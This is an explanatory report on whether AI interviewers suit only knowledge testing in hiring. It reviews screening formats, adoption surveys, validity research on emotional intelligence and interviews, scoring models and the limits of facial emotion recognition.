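# Should AI interviewers be confined to testing knowledge? Automated screening and jobs that need emotional skill

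## What is the claim, and what does an AI interviewer do?

An AI interviewer is software that asks job applicants interview questions, scores their answers, or both. Employers use it mostly for screening, the early stage of hiring when they decide which applicants go further. Many people who work in hiring accept it for testing knowledge and technical skill, but want a person to judge emotional skill, which is the ability to perceive, understand and respond well to other people's feelings and to manage one's own. On this view, AI interviewers are better suited to hiring programmers than to hiring nurses, teachers or customer-care staff, whose performance depends heavily on how they deal with others.

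Huang Tao, the human resources director of a Chinese company, clearly stated the view in *AI辅助面试火爆 算法打分靠谱吗？* (Zhou, 2026), an October 2026 China National Radio report on whether employers can rely on scoring by algorithm. Huang trusts the software when every candidate gets the same fixed questions and the employer is looking for the same traits in all of them. Huang does not extend that trust to scores for initiative and drive, or to judgments about whether someone's way of working will suit the team. Huang's reason is that the software is good at judging logic, which applicants can learn to prepare for, while soft traits do not follow a logic that it can yet judge.

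Pang Shi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Personnel Science, told the same reporter that employers use AI interviews more for basic jobs whose skills are clear and easy to standardise. She does not consider AI interviews a mature assessment tool. Even for basic jobs, she opposes giving the software a veto, because the applicant and the employer cannot sense each other as two people in a conversation do.

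Thomas Ioele, chief executive of the staffing company TalentBridge, drew a similar line when Mills (2026) asked him about this for the Newsweek article *When AI should—and shouldn’t—handle hiring*. His firm has an AI recruiter called Caroline that contacts applicants, schedules interviews and does the initial screening. He said recruiters should judge soft skills, motivation and long-term fit, and should reach the final conclusion themselves. But he also said AI screening picks up "growth potential" that a keyword search of a CV would miss, so his distinction is more between gathering information and drawing conclusions from it than between hard and soft qualities.

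HR professionals disagree about whether AI should conduct interviews on its own. BambooHR, which sells personnel software, surveyed more than 500 of them and found that 67% would trust it to do so (Tilo, 2026, *AI gets promoted to interviewer status in hiring, report finds*). Nicole Csizar, the company's senior director of HR services, disagreed and would have the software prepare questions and take notes so that the human interviewer can attend to the applicant.

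### Three versions of the claim

The claim has three overlapping versions, and an employer would act differently on each. The first is that AI should not assess emotional skill, whatever the job. The second is that AI should not interview for roles that depend on emotional skill. The third is that AI may screen candidates, but a person must take over after a certain point.

When a hospital hires nurses, the skills version of the claim lets software test drug-dose calculations but requires a person to judge how an applicant would talk to a frightened patient. The jobs version bars software from nurse hiring altogether, including the test of dose calculations. The stage version allows software to run the whole first round, including the assessment of how the applicant would talk to patients, provided that a person conducts the next round. If the job is programming, the skills version still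 requires a person to judge how the applicant works with colleagues, while the jobs version allows software to do it.

The versions also need different evidence. The skills version depends on how well software measures emotional skill compared with a human interviewer. The jobs version also needs a reason why an employer could not split the assessment and automate only the part about knowledge. The stage version protects only applicants who reach the later stage. If the software wrongly rejects a gifted nurse in the first round, no later interviewer will discover the mistake.

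Another difficulty with the jobs version is that when practitioners sort jobs, they often use a criterion other than emotional demand. Pang gives some customer service, sales and data-labelling jobs as examples of work where AI interviews are common. In *Job hunt gets an AI warm-up round*, a report for the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, Xiao found that HR executives drew the line by seniority. They accept the software for early filtering but not for deeper evaluation in mid- and senior-level roles. Customer service would be suitable for AI interviews if jobs were sorted by how standardised or junior the work is, but not if they were sorted by how much the work depends on handling other people's feelings.

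### Drawing out, scoring and deciding

An AI interviewer can ask questions, perhaps follow them up, and score the answers. It or a system connected to it can also decide who advances. Employers and researchers combine these functions in several ways.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a field experiment in which AI voice agents interviewed applicants for real jobs, but human recruiters evaluated the interviews and made the hiring decisions. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool independently scored the same interviews with applicants for technology jobs. The system tested in *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) both asks the questions and scores the answers. Recruiters then draw up a shortlist, and a hiring manager decides.

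Objections to AI interviewers usually concern one of these functions and do not automatically apply to the others. Csizar objects to AI doing the drawing out, because she wants a person present in the conversation. Huang's doubt about soft traits concerns scoring. An expert quoted in Wilson's (2026) *AI-assisted job applications move hiring’s real test to the interview* objects only to deciding, saying that technology should help people find each other faster but "shouldn't decide who gets hired". Pang objects to both the missing human exchange and the veto.

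The remedy depends on the objection. If software scores empathy badly, an employer could still have it ask the questions and have a recruiter listen to the recordings. That would not help if applicants show less warmth when nobody is there, since the recruiter would be listening for something the applicant never expressed. And people may still object to software making the decision even if it scores perfectly, because their objection can be about accountability rather than accuracy.

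Scoring candidates is harder to separate from choosing them in practice than in theory. Aka and colleagues report that recruiters on the platform they studied mostly did not open the link to the interview video and transcript. They also note that recruiters facing thousands of applications could focus on the candidates who had cleared the software's pass mark. A person would still make the shortlist, but the score would largely determine who was on it. Greenhouse, a hiring-software company, recommends a "human review checkpoint" at which a recruiter looks at the AI scores before anyone advances or is eliminated, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). How useful this checkpoint is depends on whether the recruiter looks at anything besides the score.

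WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65% of US hiring managers said AI automatically rejects applicants before a human reviews them. The figure seems to come from the survey of 1,000 HR employees behind MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026). It covers rejection at any point, including on the CV alone, so it doesn't measure how often applicants are rejected because of an AI interview. Research offers little support for rejecting applicants without human review. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, coded 40 works on AI recruitment and found none that established that software can safely make final employment decisions.

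### How an AI interview runs

In a one-way, or asynchronous, interview, the applicant records answers to set questions and nobody responds. The employer first chooses the qualities to assess, a bank of questions and the points a good answer should contain. Applicants then receive an invitation, which in the experiment by Avery and colleagues was an email saying they had passed the first screening stage. They answer on an online platform, by video or audio alone, often against a countdown. Zhou describes a recorded format of this kind as the usual one in China. In Zhou's account, the software converts the speech to text, compares the content with the scoring points and produces a score report for the employer. Some products also take speaking speed and facial features into account.

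Zheng Junping, a recent graduate from Hefei, described his AI interview to Zhou. A robot that never stopped smiling gave him five minutes to introduce himself and moved on before he had finished. He then took personality and aptitude tests and answered questions about his own field, construction costing. One question was about the usual trade name of a concrete additive. Zheng thought questions like this suited engineering, where answers are fixed, because they would pick out applicants with a technical grounding. But he had no idea how his answers were being received and felt he was talking to himself.

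A live AI interview is a spoken or written conversation in which the software replies and asks follow-up questions. The one that Aka and colleagues studied is a product of the recruitment platform micro1, with which two of the paper's authors are affiliated. It works as follows:

1. The software takes the employer's job description and generates a list of relevant skills and a plan for the interview.
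2. The applicant talks with it for 30 to 40 minutes. For each skill it asks an opening question, then follows up on the answer to probe depth of understanding, practical use and approach to problems. Technical jobs add a short coding task.
3. A large language model rates each skill from the transcript and the code, on a four-point scale that runs from "Not Familiar" to "Senior".
4. The recruiter receives these ratings with an overall score from 0 to 100, an automated proctoring score, which concerns the applicant's conduct during the test, and the link to the recording.

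Both formats borrow from the structured interview, in which every applicant gets the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. Follow-up questions make the interview somewhat less structured, because they depend on each applicant's answers. Aka and colleagues cite a long tradition of personnel research in which structured assessments predict performance better than CVs or unstructured interviews. Employers have mostly reserved structured assessments for a few finalists because they are expensive, but software removes much of the cost.

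Huang contrasts structured questions with soft traits, but a structured interview can also assess soft traits. In the *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026) experiment, an animated AI interviewer that responded in real time asked participants four spoken questions in a simulated interview for a customer-support job. The interview was structured, and it was meant to assess competencies that included empathy and interpersonal communication. Asking everyone the same questions makes the scores comparable, but it does not establish whether the scorer can recognise a good answer.

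That is a matter of validity, or how well a score predicts what it is meant to predict. Researchers usually express it as a correlation between interview scores and later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in performance that the scores account for, so a validity of 0.4 corresponds to 16%. An interview can be useful to an employer even if it leaves most of the differences between workers unexplained.

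Validity depends on what a score is used for. The same interview might predict how well people write code but very little about how they treat customers. The claim about AI interviewers is roughly that they have decent validity for knowledge and poor validity for emotional skill. A pleasant conversation is not evidence either way. Zhao and Wei observe that an automated interview can be fluent and still reward a style of communication that has nothing to do with the job. Sun Peng, who runs recruitment at a university employment platform, told Zhou that he dropped an AI interview tool after a six-month trial, partly because it marked down applicants who expressed themselves poorly but might have done technical work well.

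### Who uses AI interviewers, and for which jobs

Estimates of adoption differ widely, and most come from companies with something to sell. TestGorilla, a pre-employment testing company, found in 2025 that 21% of US organisations used generative AI for at least initial interviews (Mearian, *Employers are Using AI to Interview You*, 2025). A Resume.org survey from August 2025, reported in HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* (2025), suggests a lower share. In that survey, 57% of companies used AI in hiring, 34% of those used it in interviews, and half of those let it conduct the interview, which is about one company in ten overall.

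More recent numbers are much higher. Greenhouse polled 1,347 people who recruit or manage hiring in Australia, the US and three European countries. Human Resources Director reported in November 2026 that the poll found 52% of employers already use structured AI interviews, and 73% do or plan to within a year. But when SHRM, the professional association for human resources, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025, only 27% reported using AI in recruiting at all. SHRM reported elsewhere that the most common uses were writing job adverts, screening CVs and scheduling, so the share using AI to interview must have been smaller. Adoption has surely grown since then, but a rise from below 27% to 52% in eleven months is steep, and part of the gap probably reflects whom Greenhouse polled.

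Applicants meet AI interviewers more often than the share of employers using them would suggest. In Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring* (2026), 63% of US job seekers said they had already had an AI interview. This is possible even if only a minority of employers use the software, because job seekers apply to many employers, and the largest employers interview the most people and, according to SHRM, are the most likely to use AI in HR.

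Some of this use fits the claim well. The Institute of Student Employers, which surveys graduate recruiters in the UK, found in *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025) that people alone conduct 94–100% of in-person interviews, group tasks, role plays and case studies. Employers automate tests with clear scoring far more often. For example, 57% of employers fully automate numerical reasoning tests. Most of that automation is rule-based, and AI-only systems are still rare.

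Other employers use AI to make the judgements that Huang would withhold from software. Xiao reports that the AI interviews large Chinese employers have added to campus hiring last 20 to 30 minutes and test communication, logic and behavioural tendencies rather than technical knowledge. Beisen, which supplies Alibaba and Ant Group, says its product evaluates eight dimensions, from general ability to signs of psychological risk. In the Resume.org survey, 59% of the companies that used AI in interviews had it assess tone or body language.

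The number of applicants explains much of the pattern. Some leading Chinese internet firms had about 50 applicants for each place in 2025, and their HR teams had to remove as many as 80% at the first stage. SHRM reported in July 2026 that adoption is strongest in front-line, campus and early-career hiring, where one campaign can bring in thousands of applicants. Employers have begun to use AI interviewers for professional posts too. Many front-line jobs consist largely of dealing with the public. Mason Swofford, co-founder of the AI recruiting company Tenzo AI, told SHRM that his firm recommends a voice-only phone screen for nurses, as it does for machinists and truck drivers, because a busy nurse is more likely to take a phone call than to click on a link to a video interview.

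## What is emotional skill at work, and how well can human recruiters measure it?

In 1983 the sociologist Arlie Hochschild described how employers encouraged flight attendants and bill collectors to manage their moods and expressions with customers. She called this emotional labour and defined it as "the management of feeling to create a publicly observable facial and bodily display", sold for a wage. The display need not be friendly, since a bill collector may have to sound stern and a judge has to look neutral. Grandey and Gabriel (2015), in *Emotional Labor at a Crossroads*, reviewed the research that followed and divided emotional labour into three parts: the feelings a job requires people to show, the effort they put into showing them, and the expressions that others then see.

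The effort can be surface acting or deep acting. A nurse who hides her irritation with a rude patient is surface acting. If she reminds herself that the patient is frightened and her irritation fades, she is deep acting. In workplace studies, deep acting is more consistently linked to suitable expressions than surface acting, though laboratory experiments have found the reverse. An interviewer sees only the expression. Grandey and Gabriel also cite early research in which workers' expressions were unrelated to the moods they reported. A warm manner in an interview is therefore poor evidence of what an applicant feels, though it may be decent evidence of what patients would see.

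### Which jobs depend on emotional skill?

Researchers often ask workers how much emotional display their job demands, but the answers depend partly on the worker's personality. Ratings of whole occupations avoid some of this bias. Many come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that scores the importance of each skill to each occupation from 0 to 100. The social skills it scores include social perceptiveness (noticing how others react and understanding why) and service orientation (actively looking for ways to help).

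O*NET's *Registered Nurses* gives social perceptiveness a score of 78 and service orientation 75. In the survey behind it, 42% of nurses dealt with unpleasant, angry or discourteous people every day, and another 38% did so at least weekly. But medical knowledge scores 84, and the two most important tasks are recording patients' vital signs and giving medication while watching for side effects. Knowledge of psychology scores 90 and is hard to classify as either knowledge or emotional skill, because a nurse can learn it from a textbook but has to use it with patients.

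Customer service has the same mixture. O*NET Career Intelligence's *Customer Service Representatives*, which uses a 1-to-5 version of the scale, rates service orientation at 3.8, equivalent to 70 out of 100. On the careers site Virginia Career VIEW, the *Customer Service Representatives* page rates contact with others at 97 and being exact or accurate at 90.6. A representative has to calm the caller and get the bill right. Emergency physicians, whose work demands a great deal of technical knowledge, score 4.1 out of 5 for service orientation in Singulariki's *Service Orientation*, which also tabulates O*NET data. That is about 78 out of 100, slightly higher than registered nurses' score.

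These ratings are a problem for the jobs version of the claim, which would keep AI interviewers out of emotional-skill roles entirely. O*NET rates social perceptiveness as important (at least 3 out of 5) in 576 of 894 occupations, according to Singulariki's *Social Perceptiveness*. Using that threshold would exclude AI interviewers from 64% of occupations. A higher threshold would exclude them from fewer, but the ratings give no basis for choosing one.

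Job adverts show a similar mixture. In *人工智能技术对劳动力市场软\硬技能影响研究*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how AI affects the demand for skills, using a sample of adverts that Chinese employers placed on the recruitment site Zhaopin from 2021 to 2024. Emotional intelligence made up 3.2% of all mentions of soft skills, and 8.3% in education, training and research, the highest share of 18 occupational groups. Software and hardware development had the lowest share for communication, at 12.2% against an average of 19.9%. But another 10.2% of its soft-skill mentions were about working with other people, so even this group is not purely technical.

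Job adverts are only a rough guide to what jobs need, because employers may not mention qualities they take for granted. Zhu and colleagues found that emotional intelligence became less prominent in adverts after ChatGPT appeared, especially for occupations more exposed to AI. They attribute this partly to software taking over routine emotional exchanges with customers.

### Is emotional skill an ability or a trait?

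Psychologists disagree about what emotional intelligence is. John Mayer and Peter Salovey treat it as a mental ability with four branches: perceiving emotions, using them in thought, understanding them, and managing them in oneself and others (Kluemper, DeGroot and Choi, 2011, *Emotion Management Ability*). Suppose a patient says he is fine but grips the bed rail. A nurse with this ability notices the grip, works out that he is afraid of the operation rather than in pain, and says something that calms him. Some people do this better than others, so a test of it can have better and worse answers.

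The psychologist K. V. Petrides treats emotional intelligence as a trait, closer to personality than to ability. It consists of how people see their own emotional abilities and habits, so a questionnaire is the natural way to measure it. A person's self-perception and actual ability can differ. A nurse, for example, may sincerely believe that she reads patients well and be wrong.

Rutgers' *Emotional Intelligence in the Workplace*, a summary of a review by Robert Emmerling and Cary Cherniss, adds a third account, in which emotional intelligence is a skill that other people can observe. The dispute over AI interviewers is mostly about the ability and the observable skill, because scoring a personality questionnaire doesn't require a human interviewer.

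### How do people measure it?

The best-known ability test is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, or MSCEIT. Test takers rate how strongly faces express various emotions and how well different actions would change someone's feelings in a described situation. The widely used second version has two scoring methods. Consensus scoring gives an answer more credit if more people in a large reference sample chose it, while expert scoring uses the answers of a panel of emotion researchers. Under consensus scoring, someone who correctly sees what most people miss loses marks.

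A situational judgement test describes a problem at work and offers several responses. For a nursing job, the problem might be a daughter who accuses the ward of neglecting her father. Some tests ask which response is best, and others ask which the applicant would choose. The employer usually marks the answers against a key that experienced staff have agreed. The test is cheap to run with thousands of applicants, but it can't show whether someone who recognises a good response could deliver it to an angry person.

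In a role play, the applicant has to deliver it to an actor or assessor playing the daughter, while trained observers rate what the applicant says and does. An assessment centre combines several such exercises, often with group tasks and presentations, and pools the ratings of several assessors. It comes closest to the job and takes the most staff time.

In a structured behavioural interview, the interviewer asks each applicant to describe a past experience, such as dealing with a distressed patient. An applicant might score poorly for blaming the patient and well for explaining how they found out what was wrong and what they did about it. Because the interviewer is scoring the applicant's account of their behaviour, a good storyteller may have an advantage.

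An unstructured interview has no fixed questions or rating scale. The interviewer follows the conversation and forms an overall impression, which may well include a sense of whether the applicant is kind. Many people probably have this kind of interview in mind when they say that a person should judge emotional skill.

### How well do these methods predict performance?

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recalculated the validity of the main selection methods from existing meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), by the same researchers, discussed what the results mean for employers and raised the estimate for assessment centres from 0.29 to 0.33. The figures below are correlations with overall job performance. The last column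 gives the value that each method's validity should exceed in about nine settings out of ten.

| Method | Average validity | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Assessment centre | 0.33 | 0.17 (calculated with the earlier average of 0.29) |
| Emotional intelligence, personality-based | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Situational judgement test | 0.26 | 0.13 if it asks for the best response, 0.11 if it asks what the applicant would do |
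| Emotional intelligence, ability test | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | –0.01 |

Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but it varies widely across settings. Sackett and colleagues would describe it as 0.42 plus or minus 0.24. Employers differ in how carefully they write the questions and train the interviewers, and studies differ in how they measure performance. Unstructured interviews have less than half that validity on average, and in about one setting in ten their ratings have no relation to job performance or a slightly negative one.

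These estimates are lower than the ones the field relied on for decades. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put structured interviews at 0.51, job-knowledge tests at 0.48 and unstructured interviews at 0.38. Much of the difference comes from a statistical correction. Researchers can compare scores with job performance only among people who got the job. If the employer hired only high scorers, their scores are close together, which makes the correlation smaller than it would be among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards.

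The adjustment can be large. In an example from Sackett and colleagues, an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, which shrinks the spread of scores to 60% of its original size, and the correction raises the validity by 67%. Researchers had been applying the large correction to all the studies in these meta-analyses, but about 80% of the studies tested current employees who had been hired in some other way. For those studies, the right correction is usually below 10%.

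In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth dispute the new figures. They argue that the narrowing of scores can matter among existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but only if the old and new selection methods are very similar and the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer, which they think is unusual. If the critics are right, some human-run methods are better than the table suggests, and software would have a higher standard to meet.

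A more serious limitation is that the table does not show how well interviewers judge emotional skill. An interview is a method that can measure many different qualities. The commentary *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023) distinguishes methods from the qualities they measure in its response to Sackett and colleagues. The 0.42 for structured interviews comes from interviews on many topics, including technical experience, and it describes how well they predict overall performance rather than kindness to patients. It should not be read as a measure of how accurately interviewers judge empathy.

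Job-knowledge tests have a validity of 0.40, compared with 0.22 for ability tests of emotional intelligence. Neither figure involves AI interviewers, so knowledge was already easier to test for before they came into use. The gap may partly reflect the inclusion of jobs where emotional ability hardly matters, since a test of that ability should predict little in those jobs.

### Does emotional intelligence matter more in emotional jobs?

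In *Emotional Intelligence*, Joseph and Newman (2010) pooled studies and found that people with higher emotional ability performed better in jobs with high emotional labour but worse in jobs with little of it. Kluemper and colleagues report that, for the ability to manage emotions, the correlation with performance was 0.22 in the emotionally demanding jobs and 0.01 in the others. Joseph and Newman split the jobs only after their main analysis had found almost no effect, and the demanding group was small, so the contrast needed further testing.

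Kluemper and colleagues followed it up with two studies of people in jobs that require emotional labour. The ability to manage emotions predicted how well these workers did their tasks, even after the researchers controlled for general mental ability and personality, and it was the strongest predictor they compared. This supports the idea that emotional skill matters in such jobs, but the studies could not confirm the contrast with other jobs because they didn't include any.

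*Emotional Intelligence and Job Performance* (Grobelny, 2021), a larger meta-analysis of 99 studies, reports that the link between emotional intelligence and performance was weakest among physicians and nurses and among the strongest for bankers and debt collectors, police officers and production workers. Debt collection and policing fit Hochschild's account, but production work does not. The weak link for nurses is also surprising, because nursing is the standard example of a job that needs emotional skill. Grobelny suggests that emotional intelligence may leave medical staff more vulnerable to burnout.

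The performance measures may also miss what nurses do well. A ward manager who rates staff may notice late paperwork sooner than a good conversation with a frightened patient. If so, a low correlation would reflect the limits of the ratings more than the value of emotional skill. The same problem affects every method in the table, and would also affect an AI interviewer trained or checked against such ratings.

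Grobelny also reports higher validities than Sackett and colleagues, at 0.34 for ability tests and 0.41 to 0.49 for self-rating questionnaires. Some of the difference probably comes from corrections for the narrowed range of scores among employees, a practice Sackett and colleagues criticise. In *Why does self-reported emotional intelligence predict job performance?*, Joseph and colleagues (2015) studied "mixed" questionnaires, which combine emotional and other personal qualities, and found a correlation of 0.29 with supervisors' ratings. The correlation vanished once they accounted for personality, mental ability, emotional ability, confidence and how people rated their own performance, so the questionnaires were predicting performance mostly by measuring those other things.

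These studies make it likely that emotional ability helps in at least some emotionally demanding jobs, but they do not show that existing tests can identify the best nurses. Even Joseph and Newman's favourable validity figure of 0.22 is only about half that of a job-knowledge test.

### What is a validity worth to an employer?

Suppose an employer scores all the applicants for a job and hires the top fifth. If the scores follow a bell curve, the people hired have an average score about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. A standard deviation is the usual unit for how widely people differ, and someone one standard deviation above the mean does better than about 84% of people. To find how well the new staff should perform compared with the average applicant, the employer multiplies 1.4 by the validity:

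expected performance = 1.4 × validity

At a validity of 0.4, roughly that of a structured interview or a job-knowledge test, the result is 0.56 standard deviations. The benefit is proportional to validity, so at 0.2, roughly that of an unstructured interview, it is 0.28. If performance also follows a bell curve, about 73 of every 100 people hired at a validity of 0.4 would perform better than the average applicant, compared with 61 at 0.2 and 50 if the employer hired at random.

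More than a quarter of the people hired by the better method would therefore still perform below the applicants' average, and the employer would have rejected many others who would have done well. Every interviewer makes these errors, but an employer can reduce them by combining methods. Sackett and colleagues calculated a validity of 0.61 for a combination of six methods, including a structured interview, a situational judgement test and a cognitive ability test. If the employer used that combination to hire the top fifth of applicants, their expected performance would be about 0.85 standard deviations above the applicants' average.

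An AI interviewer that misjudges empathy in some applicants is therefore not necessarily worse than the alternative. That depends on who would otherwise judge them, and how. A ward manager who chats with each applicant for twenty minutes is a much worse judge than a trained panel with fixed questions and a scoring scale. When thousands of people apply, the employer may not be able to offer everyone either kind of interview, and the realistic alternative for many applicants is a quick look at their CV.

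Recruiters' mistakes also limit what researchers can learn by comparing software's scores with human ones, as Avery and colleagues did with interviews for technology jobs. If the software and the recruiter disagree about an applicant's warmth, the recruiter may be wrong, and if they agree, both may be making the same mistake, such as rewarding applicants who speak fluently. To find out which judged emotional skill better, researchers would need evidence of how the applicants later treated patients, pupils or customers.

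## Why might software judge knowledge better than emotional skill?

The simplest reason to expect software to judge knowledge better than emotional skill is that knowledge questions have an answer key. When an AI interviewer asked Zheng Junping for the trade name of a concrete additive, the employer could have given the software the right answer in advance. But nobody could list everything a good nurse might say to a frightened patient. Without a key, developers usually train the software on human ratings, and it then copies the raters' judgments, including their mistakes.

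### How do developers build a scoring model?

Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection*, describe a model that scores a quality called "Provides Exceptional Service". Several of the researchers worked for Modern Hire, a hiring-technology company. They had 7,017 answers from people applying to more than 50 organisations, for jobs from delivery driver to branch manager, and they proceeded roughly as follows:

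1. Psychologists picked out seven questions that all concerned this quality. Some described a situation and asked what the applicant would do, and others asked about past behaviour.
2. Two trained raters independently scored each answer from 1 to 5. Their scale was behaviourally anchored, which means that it described the kind of behaviour that earns each score.
3. If the two scores were more than a point apart, the raters discussed the answer until they came within a point of each other. The researchers then combined the scores.
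4. A deep-learning model learned to predict the combined score from the text of the answer.
5. The researchers tested the model on answers to a different question and compared its scores with the raters'.

The last step matters because a model can do well on its training examples without having learned anything that applies to new ones. HireVue, a large seller of video interviews, describes a similar process in *The science behind AI scored*. Its psychologists rated tens of thousands of answers. A large language model can score answers from written instructions, without learning from any ratings, but its developers still need a standard to check it against, usually human ratings.

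Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles Be Met With Machine Learning*, reviewed the research on machine scoring in hiring and concluded that the scores agree with human raters about as well as human raters agree with each other, at a correlation of about 0.60. But comparing the scores with human ratings cannot reveal a mistake that the raters share, such as a preference for fluent speakers, because the model learns it from them.

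### How far do raters agree about emotional skill?

In *AVI-Personality*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) recorded 646 people in one-way interviews for an imaginary management traineeship. Professional recruiters rated them on four qualities. Two of these, collegiality and social versatility, are close to emotional skill. Collegiality includes interest in others and willingness to help them, and social versatility is the ability to adapt to a wide range of social situations. Agreement among the recruiters was 0.37 for collegiality and 0.36 for social versatility, on an index where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was higher, between 0.65 and 0.82, among a separate group of raters who judged the applicants' personalities from questions written for that purpose.

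The personality raters had nine hours of training and better-targeted questions, which may explain much of the difference. If so, the low agreement on collegiality is partly due to a flaw in the procedure that employers could fix. The recruiters agreed no more closely on integrity (0.32), so the problem isn't limited to social qualities.

Poor agreement limits how well anyone can check a model. The correlation between a set of ratings and any other measure cannot normally exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability:

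highest possible correlation = √reliability

If the ratings have a reliability of 0.37, even a model that measured collegiality perfectly would correlate with them at no more than about 0.61. At a reliability of 0.82, the limit is about 0.91. Researchers who see a modest correlation for a social quality therefore can't easily tell whether the model is inaccurate or the ratings are unreliable.

The recruiters also had trouble telling the qualities apart. Their ratings of the four qualities and of overall performance were so closely correlated that a statistical analysis found a single underlying factor. Someone who made a good impression tended to get high marks for everything, so a model trained on the collegiality ratings would learn mostly to predict that general impression.

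Language models that score answers directly may have the same weakness. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, 117 people answered questions about collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking, and a language model's scores for these skills were substantially correlated. Some overlap is natural, since people who communicate well probably also collaborate better. But the four scores may give an employer much less information than four independent measures would.

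### Does the answer-key argument hold?

The argument is right about how the software learns, but it distinguishes closed questions from open ones better than it distinguishes knowledge from emotional skill. Many knowledge questions have no answer key either. If an interviewer asks a programmer how to redesign a slow database, there may be several good answers, and developers again need experts to rate them. Situational judgement tests, meanwhile, do have a key for questions about handling people.

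A human interviewer has no answer key for empathy either. A model trained on the combined judgement of several careful raters may well be more consistent than one tired recruiter, even if it reproduces some of their prejudices. To show that the recruiter is better, a defender of the claim has to identify something the recruiter detects and the model does not.

Employers can also compare interview scores with how people perform after hiring, instead of relying on ratings of the interview. Campion cites a study by Liff and colleagues in which machine-scored interviews predicted supervisors' ratings of call-centre and maintenance employees. Across the research, Campion says machine scores are about as valid as mental ability tests, whose validity is 0.20 before statistical correction and 0.40 after. The higher figure depends partly on the kind of correction that Sackett and colleagues think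 researchers have overdone. The call-centre result still counts against the view that software can't assess people for customer-facing work, although a supervisor's rating covers much more than how someone treats callers.

A better version of the argument concerns what an interviewer may conclude when an applicant leaves something out. An applicant who can't name the additive has shown a gap in their knowledge, but one who describes treating a patient and doesn't mention the patient's feelings may have ignored them, or may have thought the interviewer wanted the clinical facts. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, argues that scoring systems should distinguish evidence of bad practice from missing evidence, and should make no recommendation when too much is missing.

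Alsayed tested this idea on 540 invented answers to questions about software engineering, customer support and operations. The strictest version of the system recommended an applicant only if it found good evidence, backed by quotations from the answer, on all three criteria for a skill, and if rewording the answer did not change the result. In the final test, it made a recommendation for 85% of answers and disagreed with the reference judgements on 3.8% of those. Without the checks on quotations and rewording, it made a recommendation for 93% and disagreed on 4.5%. The rewording check withheld 11 further recommendations, 10 of which had matched the reference. A language model wrote the answers and AI helped to produce the reference judgements, so the test shows how many recommendations such caution withholds, but not whether it would make the system judge real applicants more accurately.

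### Can software read feelings from a face or voice?

Another argument is that emotional skill shows in the face and voice, and that software reads these badly. The best-known evidence comes from *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), which reviewed the research on whether facial movements reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Companies were selling software on the assumption that they do.

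The Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a summary of the review, lists four tests that an expression such as a scowl would have to pass before anyone could treat it as a sign of anger:

- **Reliability:** people scowl whenever they are angry.
- **Specificity:** people rarely scowl when they are not angry.
- **Generalisability:** both of these hold across different studies and populations.
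- **Validity:** the people in the studies really were angry.

Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance, but that the link is weak. They found hardly any good evidence that these expressions are specific to those emotions. They concluded that commercial software can detect facial movements, but that using it to decide what people feel was premature.

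A facial expression can be poor evidence of an emotion if people also make it for other reasons. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants are angry and 25 of them scowl. If one in ten of the others also scowls, perhaps while concentrating on a hard question, 90 people who aren't angry will scowl too. Software that treated every scowl as anger would be wrong about 90 of the 115 people who scowled, or 78%.

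Some emotion researchers are less sceptical. Alan Cowen and three colleagues replied that people express more than 20 emotions, through the voice and body as well as the face, and that large-scale statistical modelling could map them. Some later evidence supports them. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 emotive videos, and their expressions very accurately predicted the average feeling each video produced. But individuals varied a great deal, and an employer has to judge each applicant individually.

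Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, criticise research for still relying on posed faces and confusing what a face looks like with what its owner feels. According to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* (2026), some emotions, such as envy and regret, appear to have no distinctive facial expression, and observers may need context to recognise them. Software can match people at labelling emotions in recordings, but those labels are guesses about what someone feels, and Barrett and colleagues found human observers unreliable too.

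Even perfect emotion recognition would measure how an applicant felt during the interview, not how well they manage their own feelings and deal with other people's. A nurse who is terrified of interviews may still be excellent at the job. Emotion recognition might help to show whether an applicant stays calm under pressure, but the pressure of being recorded is not much like that of working on a busy ward.

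### Why did HireVue give up facial analysis?

HireVue once scored applicants' facial expressions along with their answers. According to EPIC (2021), a US privacy group, the company claimed that its tools could measure "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes". EPIC filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019, calling the tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias. HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020 and announced the change in January 2021. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reports the company's explanation that language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis no longer added significant value.

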